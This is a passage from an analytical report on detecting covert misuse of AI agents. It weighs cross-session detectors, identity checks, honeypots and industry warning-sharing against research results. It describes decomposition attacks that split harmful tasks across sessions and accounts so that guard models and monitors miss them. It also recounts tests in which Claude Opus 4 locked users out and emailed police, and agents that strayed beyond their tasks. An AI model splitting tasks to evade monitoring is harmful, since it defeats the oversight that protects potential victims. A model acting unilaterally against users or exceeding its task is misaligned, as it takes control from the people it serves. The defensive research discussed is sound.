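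Prediction 4, that exposure comes mainly where the parts of an operation meet, holds in the cases with a detailed account of how the operation was discovered. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 false news sites that looked unconnected. Several of them exposed the operation by publishing almost identical articles within three minutes, and their shared hosting led investigators to a single account. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit found the attacker in the Mexican case because the attacker's conversations with Claude, which contained the whole plan in one place, were publicly accessible.

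In one clear exception, a single task exposed the operation. In May 2026 an automated check at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of researchers and used a competitor's model for work that Claude refused. The shared platform only showed how large the operation was. For most of its cases, Anthropic says only that its own investigations or detection systems found them, so the prediction rests on few examples.

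The evidence for prediction 5, that operators favour replaceable workers and borrowed identities, is stronger. Besides the users of stolen keys, a man producing false news in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts, and people working for the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of an effort to copy Claude's abilities. Accounts in an operator's own name should be easier to trace than these, so the pattern probably doesn't result from which operators get caught. The pattern is weaker among officials and contractors doing long, office-like work. For example, the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, apparently used only one subscription.

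## Detecting a plan spread over many sessions

A detector that reads one session at a time is much like an investigator who interviews one member of a cell. The member may answer every question truthfully and still not reveal the plan, because he never knew it, so better questions would not help. The guard models in DecompBench let through about 97 percent of the parts for the same reason.

Unlike the investigator, the provider may already have the other sessions in its logs. Searching these sessions together for misuse is called cross-session detection. It is hard to pick out the few requests that belong together without accusing the many people whose ordinary work includes the same kinds of requests.

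### A record for each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a record of each user's queries would help. To find questions that an operator would gain from splitting, they started with thousands of machine-written biology questions and kept 50 that capable models could answer, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, then broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to a stronger model and combined the answers.

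GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the dangerous questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When the questions were split up, the weak model and GPT-5 together answered 50.6 percent correctly. But the questions were multiple choice, and the weak model scored about 30 percent on its own, so adding GPT-5 gained the operator about 20 percentage points.

Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The harmless items were parts of biology questions that models answer freely, so the two groups looked alike. Llama Guard, a small guard model, scored 0.60 on individual split questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised its score to 0.76, well below the 0.89 it reached on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model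 into answering.

A record of each user's latest queries worked only while many of them were harmful, so Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and had a second model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to only 0.79 with the small trained model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Combining queries seems to help much more when the second model can identify what they have in common.

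With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of real cases, the user-level record had a precision (the share of alarms that are right) of 13 to 19 percent, whether one query in ten or one in 4,000 was harmful. The precision of the check on single queries fell from 16 percent to almost nothing as harmful queries became rarer. Harmless traffic therefore had little effect on the record's precision, but more than four in five of its alarms were still wrong.

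### What separate sessions add

DecompBench compared whole tasks with fully split ones. *Magnet*, from August 2026, added a condition in between to show how much of the operator's advantage comes from the agent's forgetting. The researchers divided two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device, into a few parts with innocent explanations. They gave the parts to nine models in three ways: all in one request, one after another in the same conversation, or each to a new agent that received only the earlier results it needed. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

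The average success rate was 18.7 percent when the request was made all at once, 26 percent when it was split over several turns, and 37.4 percent when it was split over separate sessions. Splitting the request within one conversation added about 7 percentage points, and clearing the agent's memory between parts added another 11. Refusals accounted for fewer of the failures the more the request was spread out.

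A run counted as a success if a language model judged that it had produced at least half the components on a checklist. Half a phishing kit may be of little use, so the percentages probably overstate how often an operator would have got something that worked. The averages also hide large differences between models. Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the components of the incendiary device in any condition. The researchers consider 20 runs per combination too few to rank the models.

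### Counting what a user has obtained

Users can mislead a detector that judges intent from their requests by stating a false purpose, as GTG-1002 did when it claimed to be testing defences. The detector in *Magnet*, also called Magnet, ignores what the user says and examines only what the agent produced.

Experts first write a library of harmful plans and list the capabilities that each plan requires. A capability here is something concrete that a session can yield, such as a working web form or a drafted email. A language model then reads the agent's output from each session j and returns a list vⱼ of ones and zeros, with a one for every capability the session produced. The detector combines the lists of all m sessions under one user ID:

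V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

An entry in V is 1 if at least one session produced the corresponding capability. The alarm sounds when V contains at least a chosen fraction of the capabilities that any one plan requires.

Suppose a plan needs four capabilities and the detector raises an alarm when a user has obtained any three. The user's first session gives 1000, with one digit for each capability. The second session is harmless and gives 0000, and the third gives 0101. The combined result, V, is 1101, which triggers the alarm. Repeating the first session or adding a hundred harmless ones would not change V. The reviewer also gets a list of the capabilities the user has obtained, which is easier to check than a score alone.

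The dimensions of the Iraqi supergun's tubes gave British steelmakers the same kind of evidence, whatever the order said the tubes were for.

A drawback of tracking capability is that an honest security tester and an intruder may obtain exactly the same things. The researchers accept this and propose keeping stated intent as a separate signal, so that a provider can weigh capability and intent differently for different customers.

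The combined list also never gets shorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of an innocent programmer's sessions has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a given capability. After 1,000 sessions, the chance that she has produced it at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the alarm requires three such capabilities and they arise independently, the chance that she has set it off by then is 25 percent. Busy, long-standing customers would therefore come under suspicion more often than new ones unless old entries expired.

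### How well it worked

The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another ranked all of a user's messages by their similarity to known harmful capabilities and gave the top 20 to a language model for a single verdict. The third was Magnet. All three used the same language model and the same library of plans.

They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

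F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision that catches one case in ten has an F1 of 18 percent.

The report on Magnet gives its recall as 75.0 percent and its F1 as 84.0 percent. Solving the formula for P gives a precision of about 95.5 percent. The counts below assume that half the scenarios were attacks, which fits all the published percentages.

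| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Top 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Joining the sessions let Magnet catch 51 more attacks than the separate checks did, with three more false alarms. It caught only five more attacks than the ranked messages did, with one fewer false alarm, and that difference could easily be chance. These results are therefore good evidence for joining a user's records, but weak evidence that counting capabilities is the best way to do it.

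The researchers also tested the two joined methods on histories padded with repeated material. At the highest level of padding, recall fell from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet and from 59 to 43 percent for the ranked messages. At moderate levels, though, the ranked messages did about as well as Magnet or better. Their recall before padding was also only 59 percent in this test, compared with 72 percent in the main one, so the measurements don't look very stable.

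### A million users

Half the scenarios in the test were attacks. Attacks make up a far smaller share of what a provider's real customers do, so precision would be far lower in practice, though recall would hardly change.

Six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios is a rate of about 3.6 percent. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented error rates, that 100 of a provider's million users are misusing its agents. Magnet would catch 75 of them. It would also flag about 3.6 percent of the other 999,900, or about 35,700 innocent people. About one alarm in 480 would be right, compared with 95 percent of alarms in the test, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

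The 35,700 figure is uncertain because it rests on six cases. A 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.3 to 7.6 percent, or 13,000 to 76,000 false alarms. The harmless scenarios were also an odd mixture of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Failed attacks probably trigger more alarms than normal work does, which would make the true rate lower. But casual conversations contain less code and fewer finished products than a professional customer's work, which would make the true rate higher.

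A provider could not close 35,800 accounts on this evidence, so it would need a second stage of review. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, to review them all once. Suppose the provider accepts that reviewers will wrongly clear one real case in ten, and wants at least half of the alarms that remain after review to be real cases. About 68 real cases would remain, so at most 68 of the 35,700 false alarms could remain too. Reviewers would have to clear 99.8 percent of the innocent people, or 99.98 percent if the provider wanted nine in ten of the remaining alarms to be real cases.

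Reading the same conversations again is unlikely to achieve that, because a reviewer would tend to be misled by whatever misled the detector. The second stage needs information the first lacked, such as who the customer is and whether the owner of a network agreed to a test. Without it, people whose honest work resembles misuse are the most likely to be wrongly penalized. OpenAI, for example, banned a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering, then restored it 11 days later with an apology.

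The detector is much more useful when someone has already narrowed the search. If investigators used it only on accounts connected to a known case, and one in ten of those belonged to a misuser, about 70 percent of its alarms would be correct. Mulligan's advice about paper cups works for the same reason.

### Joining records from different accounts

Magnet combines sessions that share a user ID, so it cannot connect an operator's different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. Most requests get no further checks. When a group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.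 The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 computer security attacks, each divided among several agents, in ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the joined monitor caught between 81 and 87 percent of the attacks while refusing 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught 75 percent while refusing 2.7 percent. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, both monitors did worse. When each refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations, the joined monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and the standard one caught 55 percent.

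Even with its second stage, this design is still far from what a large provider would need. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, wrongly refusing 1.47 percent of the harmless ones means about 400 wrongful refusals, which is more than the total number of harmful conversations. Real traffic would contain a far smaller share of attacks, so at the same rate the ratio of wrongful refusals to attacks would be even higher.

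Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found ways to hide related requests from it. The researchers fixed some of these weaknesses but concluded that a determined attacker could still complete part of a task. The testing also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to trick a model tend to reuse variants of the same request across sessions and accounts.

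A language model can miss an attack spread over many sessions even when it reads them all together. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model all the messages from many sessions in chronological order. Its recall fell by about half when the attacks were reworded so that no single session revealed them, and the recall of a judge that read each session separately fell by about as much. The combined log fitted easily into the model's input, so the model missed evidence it had been given. A memory limited to the 50 most telling fragments held up best. Azarafrooz used only 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

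### Where cross-session detection stops

All of these methods depend on something that connects the sessions, so detection is likely to fail when the provider can't link an operator's accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that none of ten detection policies could reliably stop split attacks while keeping wrongful blocks low.

Magnet can also recognise only plans that experts have already written down. The test did not measure the effect of this limitation, because the library covered the same kinds of plan as the attacks. Magnet's recall against an unfamiliar plan could be close to zero. Human counterintelligence has a similar limitation, but a suspicious steelmaker can report an odd order without knowing what weapon it is for.

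A provider also can't combine records it doesn't have, such as those from a downloaded model that an operator uses alongside the provider's own. Even the provider's own records may not last long enough. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026 the company has kept requests and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only when its systems analyse many requests together. The earliest records of a three-month plan would still be deleted before the plan was complete. A provider could keep each user's short list of capabilities after deleting the conversations, but it would then hold a permanent file of suspicions about every customer, most of them innocent.

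Many customers in regulated industries found even 30 days difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the logs stay in storage the customer controls, Anthropic's software scans them for patterns across sessions, and alarms go to the customer's own staff. This could make the second stage much better, since a bank's security team can ask an employee what he was doing. The arrangement should work well against stolen keys and dishonest employees, but it would do little about a customer who was himself the operator, because he would receive the alarm.

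### Predictions 3 and 7

Prediction 3 was that checks on single tasks miss most schemes and that joined records catch more. The second part is well supported. Joined records caught more in the tests of both monitors, and Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at equal false-alarm rates, as the prediction requires. In the heavier traffic in their study, the advantage was about 11 points, much less than the 30 points in the Magnet test. Azarafrooz's result adds the condition that something has to select the relevant fragments first.

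How many attacks separate checks miss depends on the test. They missed 55 percent in the Magnet scenarios but only 25 to 45 percent in the simulated traffic, so it is too strong to say that they generally miss most attacks. The researchers built all these attacks themselves, and real operators may be more careful or much more careless.

Prediction 7, that wider suspicion falls mostly on innocent people, holds for any search for rare plans among ordinary customers. With Magnet's error rates, most alarms would be false unless more than about one in 22 users were misusers.

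The prediction may not hold for more common offences. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but successful appeals amounted to fewer than four in every thousand bans. Many wrongly banned people may never have appealed, so the true share of mistakes could be much higher. But the bans cover every breach of Anthropic's rules, including use from countries it does not serve. That breach is common and easy to establish, so a broad check for it could well be right most of the time.

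## Identity checks, decoys, tip-offs and shared warnings

Congressman Patman and the *Ramparts* reporters exposed the CIA's fronts by following tax forms from one foundation to the next. An AI provider has comparable records, normally a name, an email address and a means of payment for each account. These can connect accounts that look unrelated, and may also show who is asking, which the provider can't establish from the text of a session.

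### Who the customer is

Anthropic now asks some customers to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic refuses photocopies, student cards and employee badges. That seems wise, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card.

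Security researchers who want capabilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary accounts must pass an identity check. Since September 2026, individual members of the programme have also needed a hardware key, a small device that must be present at login, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The device makes a verified person's account much harder to take over, but it would probably not have stopped the thieves who used stolen API keys, because software can use those keys without anyone logging in.

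Payments can link accounts that have different names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which is about companies that secretly trained their own models on Claude's answers, reports that accounts linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

Resellers are the main weakness. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so customers there buy access from resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News (2026), one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. If every account needed a real person with a passport, at $20 per person, 20,000 accounts would cost $400,000 before any replacements, while a spy who needs five accounts would pay $100. The spy could presumably find five people, since recruiters already find strangers willing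 to burn warehouses. Identity checks should therefore do much more damage to resellers than to a small, patient operation.

Confirming that a document is genuine also does little to establish its holder's purpose. The Rabb foundation was a real charity, and its registration would have passed any check. OpenAI recently banned accounts that had drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company with a website and staff profiles on LinkedIn. The users wrote their requests in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong. OpenAI concluded that they were working from the mainland, which a company registration number would not have shown. OpenAI does not expect the questions in its application form for businesses, *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, to prevent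 all misuse.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose extending identification to the agents themselves. An agent dealing with a power company or another operator of critical infrastructure would present the same cryptographic credential on each visit. Hostile agents would have a stolen credential or none, so the main benefit may be that defenders could rule out honest agents and concentrate on the rest.

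### Bait

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, found an intruder in the system. To keep him connected long enough to trace, Stoll invented a secret military project and filled its files with tedious official prose. The files included an offer to mail further documents, and a man in Pittsburgh later wrote to request them. He could have known about the offer only through the intruder, a West German who was selling what he found to the KGB.

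Marked information works in a similar way. A security service gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document, and the version that turns up abroad shows who leaked it. Ten sentences with two possible wordings each can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) readers. A company could give each of its AI agents access to a different false password. If somebody tried to use one, the company would know which session to examine.

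Engineers call a decoy computer system a honeypot. It has no legitimate users, so almost any visit is suspicious. This largely avoids the false alarms that broad searches such as Magnet's produce. If 100 of a million visitors to a network were hostile, and a decoy caught only ten of them along with one in every 100,000 innocent visitors, half its alarms would be right. With the same share of hostile users, about one in 480 of Magnet's alarms would be right, though Magnet would catch far more of the hostile users.

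Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI, adapted a common honeypot to detect AI agents among its visitors. It hid instructions in the text visitors saw, telling them to run a command that no human or ordinary attack program would have a reason to run. Criminals also use planted instructions, to take over other people's agents. Palisade also measured how quickly visitors replied, because agents answer much faster than people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the honeypot had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible AI agents, three of which both tests confirmed.

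That is about one possible agent in 1.5 million attempts, but agents aren't necessarily rare in serious attacks. Most of the traffic was probably random scanning, and a skilled operator would have little interest in such a target. The tests also detect only agents working without a human, so they would miss a person typing commands on a model's advice.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the design of an agent honeypot into four problems: attracting agents, deceiving them, gathering evidence and integrating it with other defences. A simple login service on the open internet attracts mostly scanners, while a copy of an industrial control system should interest more capable attackers. A decoy for catching insiders belongs where no employee or authorised agent has a reason to look. A decoy should not be too vulnerable, because a server with every known flaw looks suspicious.

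The agent's own instructions would be the most valuable evidence, since they might contain both the operator's aims and the cover story. But an agent that detects an attempt to extract them may leave before the defender has learned anything. A cheap decoy that shows only a login page will record little. One that runs real services can record an attack from beginning to end, but costs much more to build and maintain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that costs range from a few thousand dollars for a simple ready-made decoy to tens of millions for a very large deployment. Amazon already runs a network with tens of thousands of sensors. Integrating a decoy with other defenses mostly means getting its alarms to somebody who can act on them and comparing them with alarms elsewhere.

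There is good evidence that decoys fool people. In the largest study of their effectiveness, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers engaged with decoys on a network, even those who knew it contained some. AI agents may be harder to fool, because once someone adds a way to recognise decoys to a popular attack framework, everyone who uses the framework has it.

A honeypot also catches only attackers who touch it, so it can't reveal a model that writes malicious software on a private machine. Innocent AI agents may set off more alarms than innocent people do. The agents in OpenAI's July test explored well beyond their task, though no operator told them to. An agent touching a honeypot may therefore show that it exceeded its limits, but not that anyone was misusing it.

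### Workers who speak up

Michael Wood, the steel firm Walter Somers and the teenager in Rivne all reported what they knew, though officials kept no proper record of the firm's warning.

An AI agent that doubts a cover story can question the user or refuse, and several agents in the published cases did both. Refusal alone often achieves little. OpenAI describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of false accounts.

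Some agents have done more than refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4 in staged scenarios of serious wrongdoing. When the model had suitable tools and instructions to take initiative, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and police. Many people objected to software that might report them.

The case for letting agents report wrongdoing rests on how schemes that relied on human staff failed. Sometimes an insider was the only person who both saw the wrongdoing and disapproved of it. If an operator replaces his human staff with agents, there may be nobody left to report it. An agent that can only refuse also leaves the operator free to try again, as the operator in Malaysia did.

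The argument against letting agents report misconduct to outsiders is that an agent usually knows too little to accuse anyone. Its evidence is text that somebody supplied, which may be a test, fiction or a forgery. Someone could harm a rival by planting false evidence where the rival's agent would read it. Providers handle so many sessions that even a very low error rate would produce many false accusations, and police have no established way of questioning an agent. In its 2026 guidance for Claude, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, but it tells the model to rule out unauthorised reporting for now because it does not yet trust the model's judgement enough.

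That seems the better policy at present, provided that agents can report their doubts elsewhere. A company could let its agents alert its security staff, or the provider if the customer is the operator. Unlike the officials who heard from Walter Somers, the provider can look up the same customer's other requests.

Prediction 6 was that some workers notice when a task does not fit its cover story, which helps only if they can report it. The first half is well supported, since agents remarked on such a mismatch both in the Mexican case and during the attack on Hugging Face. The second half mostly holds too. Both of those attacks continued, as did the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, whereas the blocked request for help with a virus grant led Anthropic's investigators to a whole platform. But an operator who gave up after the first refusal would seldom appear in a published case,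 so the record probably understates how often a refusal is enough to stop one. The prediction also assumed that agents would use a reporting channel, which is doubtful, since hardly any of those in the Hugging Face attack considered alerting a human.

### Warnings between companies

Each AI company may have only part of the information about an operation, as British departments did with the supergun. OpenAI notes that operators rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work.

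Companies' main arrangement for sharing what they know is a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement dates from March 2025 and covers weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

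The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. It gives no count of warnings and no example of a warning stopping an operation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) calls the agreement "narrowly scoped". The Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A front organisation that pays for ChatGPT and has it write ordinary reports would not obviously meet that definition.

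Informal exchange is better documented. OpenAI, for example, tipped off Meta about the International Burke Institute. Anthropic shared intelligence from its September 2026 cases with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Companies also publish their findings. The Future of Life Institute lists seven OpenAI reports on misuse between February 2024 and June 2025. Operators can read public reports too, which is one reason to keep technical indicators private.

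Mittelsteadt and colleagues want a new international exchange where model providers and cloud companies would pool signs of attacks by agents, along with a standard format for alerts. Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, told Congress in June 2026 that strengthening those channels would be quicker than building new institutions. He also identified a problem that any exchange would face, which is that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them tell one another, and on whether information they give the government voluntarily might become public.

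Reports that companies are legally required to make about incidents may help officials understand a pattern, but they will seldom arrive in time to warn the next victim. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* distinguishes such reports, which usually go one way from a company to an authority after the event, from containing an incident as it happens. California's frontier AI law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ShinyHunters affiliates took only a day and a half to copy their victims' login tokens. The law is also aimed at extreme harm and loss of control over models, so most of the operations that Anthropic disclosed in September would probably fall outside it.

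Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into honeypots run by researchers, and other defenders then blocked those companies.

These practices add a little evidence on prediction 4, that operations are exposed mainly where their parts meet. The campaign against the Japanese prime minister fits, because the status reports brought its parts together. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds misuse through its own detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Wider use of honeypots could weaken the prediction, since a decoy can expose an attack through a single careless step.

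### Warning the people, and the models, most likely to help

Ukraine's security service warned parents about the "quest games" in Kharkiv. In December 2024, it and the police also opened a Telegram chatbot where people could report Russian recruiters, many of whom use Telegram to find recruits. Authorities also warn potential victims of fraud. The FBI issued a public alert about a scam in which fake lawyers offered to recover money that people had lost to other scams, and OpenAI later banned accounts involved in it.

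The effect of such campaigns is hard to measure because nobody counts the teenagers who ignore a recruiter's message. The campaigns should help most with people who misunderstand what they are being asked to do, like the boys carrying bombs in Ivano-Frankivsk. A recruit who already suspects that Russia is paying him, and does not mind, will learn nothing from them.

Training an AI agent to doubt certain stories is the nearest equivalent, and it has the advantage of reaching every copy the provider runs. But making the agent suspicious in general would also penalise honest users, like the student network defenders whom Campbell and colleagues studied. It would be better to teach it to ask for evidence that a liar could not easily supply. Before testing a website, for example, an agent could ask the user to place a particular code on it, as companies that issue website certificates already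 do to check who controls a site. GTG-1002 would have had to place such a code on the websites of about thirty organisations before breaking into them.

This wouldn't help against an intruder who already controlled the site. It is also less useful for work that has no obvious owner to ask, such as an article or social research. In those cases a provider can only check the customer, or keep a record in case it later matches other information.

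### Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. In 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and warned that Moscow had a spy inside the agency. He also predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. When another officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's account, Angleton and others took the contradictions as a sign that Golitsyn was right. The CIA imprisoned Nosenko for more than three years without trial and later accepted that he was genuine.

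About 40 CIA officers came under suspicion during the search for the spy, and investigators looked closely at 14 of them. None turned out to be working for Moscow. Several lost their careers, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the agency to compensate some of them. The search also disrupted the CIA's work against the Soviet Union, because officers who believed that most defectors were false had little reason to recruit more.

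The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) explains that people still dispute how much damage Angleton did. His defenders insist that he protected far more operations than he harmed, while the journalist David Wise blamed him for ruining the careers of dozens of innocent people. Nobody has found a senior Soviet spy in the CIA of those years, but this doesn't show that Angleton kept one out, since there may never have been one. The reaction against him may also have done harm, because officers became reluctant to suspect their colleagues. Aldrich Ames sold secrets for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994.

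Angleton could use his theory to explain away almost any evidence against it, and a provider could make the same mistake. If a model treats a claim of permission as a sign of trickery, an honest security tester who mentions having permission will look more suspicious. If a reviewer sees only the flagged conversations, the customer's ordinary explanation will look like a cover story. An appeal is useful only if the customer can produce new evidence and someone is willing to be persuaded by it.

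Prediction 7 was that wider suspicion falls mostly on innocent people. Angleton's hunt is an extreme case in its favour, since every known suspect was innocent, but a single search for a spy who may not have existed is weak evidence of how often suspects are usually innocent. Honeypots raise few false alarms because they watch a very small area, so they don't contradict the prediction.

Joining user records can reduce privacy even when no one makes a false accusation. People ask AI systems about their health, marriages, debts and politics, often in separate conversations that reveal little individually. A provider that links these conversations to a passport can assemble a more intimate file than most cards in the East German index could have held. Some customers with good reasons for anonymity, such as an employee deciding whether to expose an employer, may stop asking AI systems for help.

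Anthropic promises to use identity data only to verify people and meet its legal and safety obligations, and not to train models on it. It will disclose the data when valid legal process requires it to, so a customer's privacy also depends on the courts and governments that can demand it. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI companies collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. It also reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about such data being concentrated among vendors.

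Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona for identity checks. Anthropic does not copy the documents and selfies onto its own systems, which leaves fewer places for a thief to attack, but a break-in at Persona could expose customers of both companies. In principle, Persona could also notice one person opening accounts at both. Linking accounts this way would help investigators, but it should worry everyone else.

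### Models without a provider

Most of these practices stop working when an operator runs an open-weight model, which its developer has released for download, on a private computer. No company then checks the operator's identity, receives the agent's reports or holds logs to compare with another company's.

Operators already use such models. The reports that the Chinese user gave ChatGPT to edit described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, in the wider campaign. Meserole warns that companies can train a new model on a leading model's answers, which transfers much of its ability but not its safeguards, and then release the new model for anyone to download. Identity checks at the leading companies may delay this, but they cannot undo a release.

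Defenders then have to rely on the operation's contact with other people or their systems. A honeypot works the same way whichever model the attacker runs, and Palisade's hidden instructions need no cooperation from a provider. The operator may still need to rent a server, register a web address or pay a courier, and each of these can leave a record. Human recruits can still go to the police. An operator who runs the model on his own machine and uses it only to plan or write may leave none of these traces. Investigators would then have to find him through the people and organisations he deals with, as they did before AI agents.
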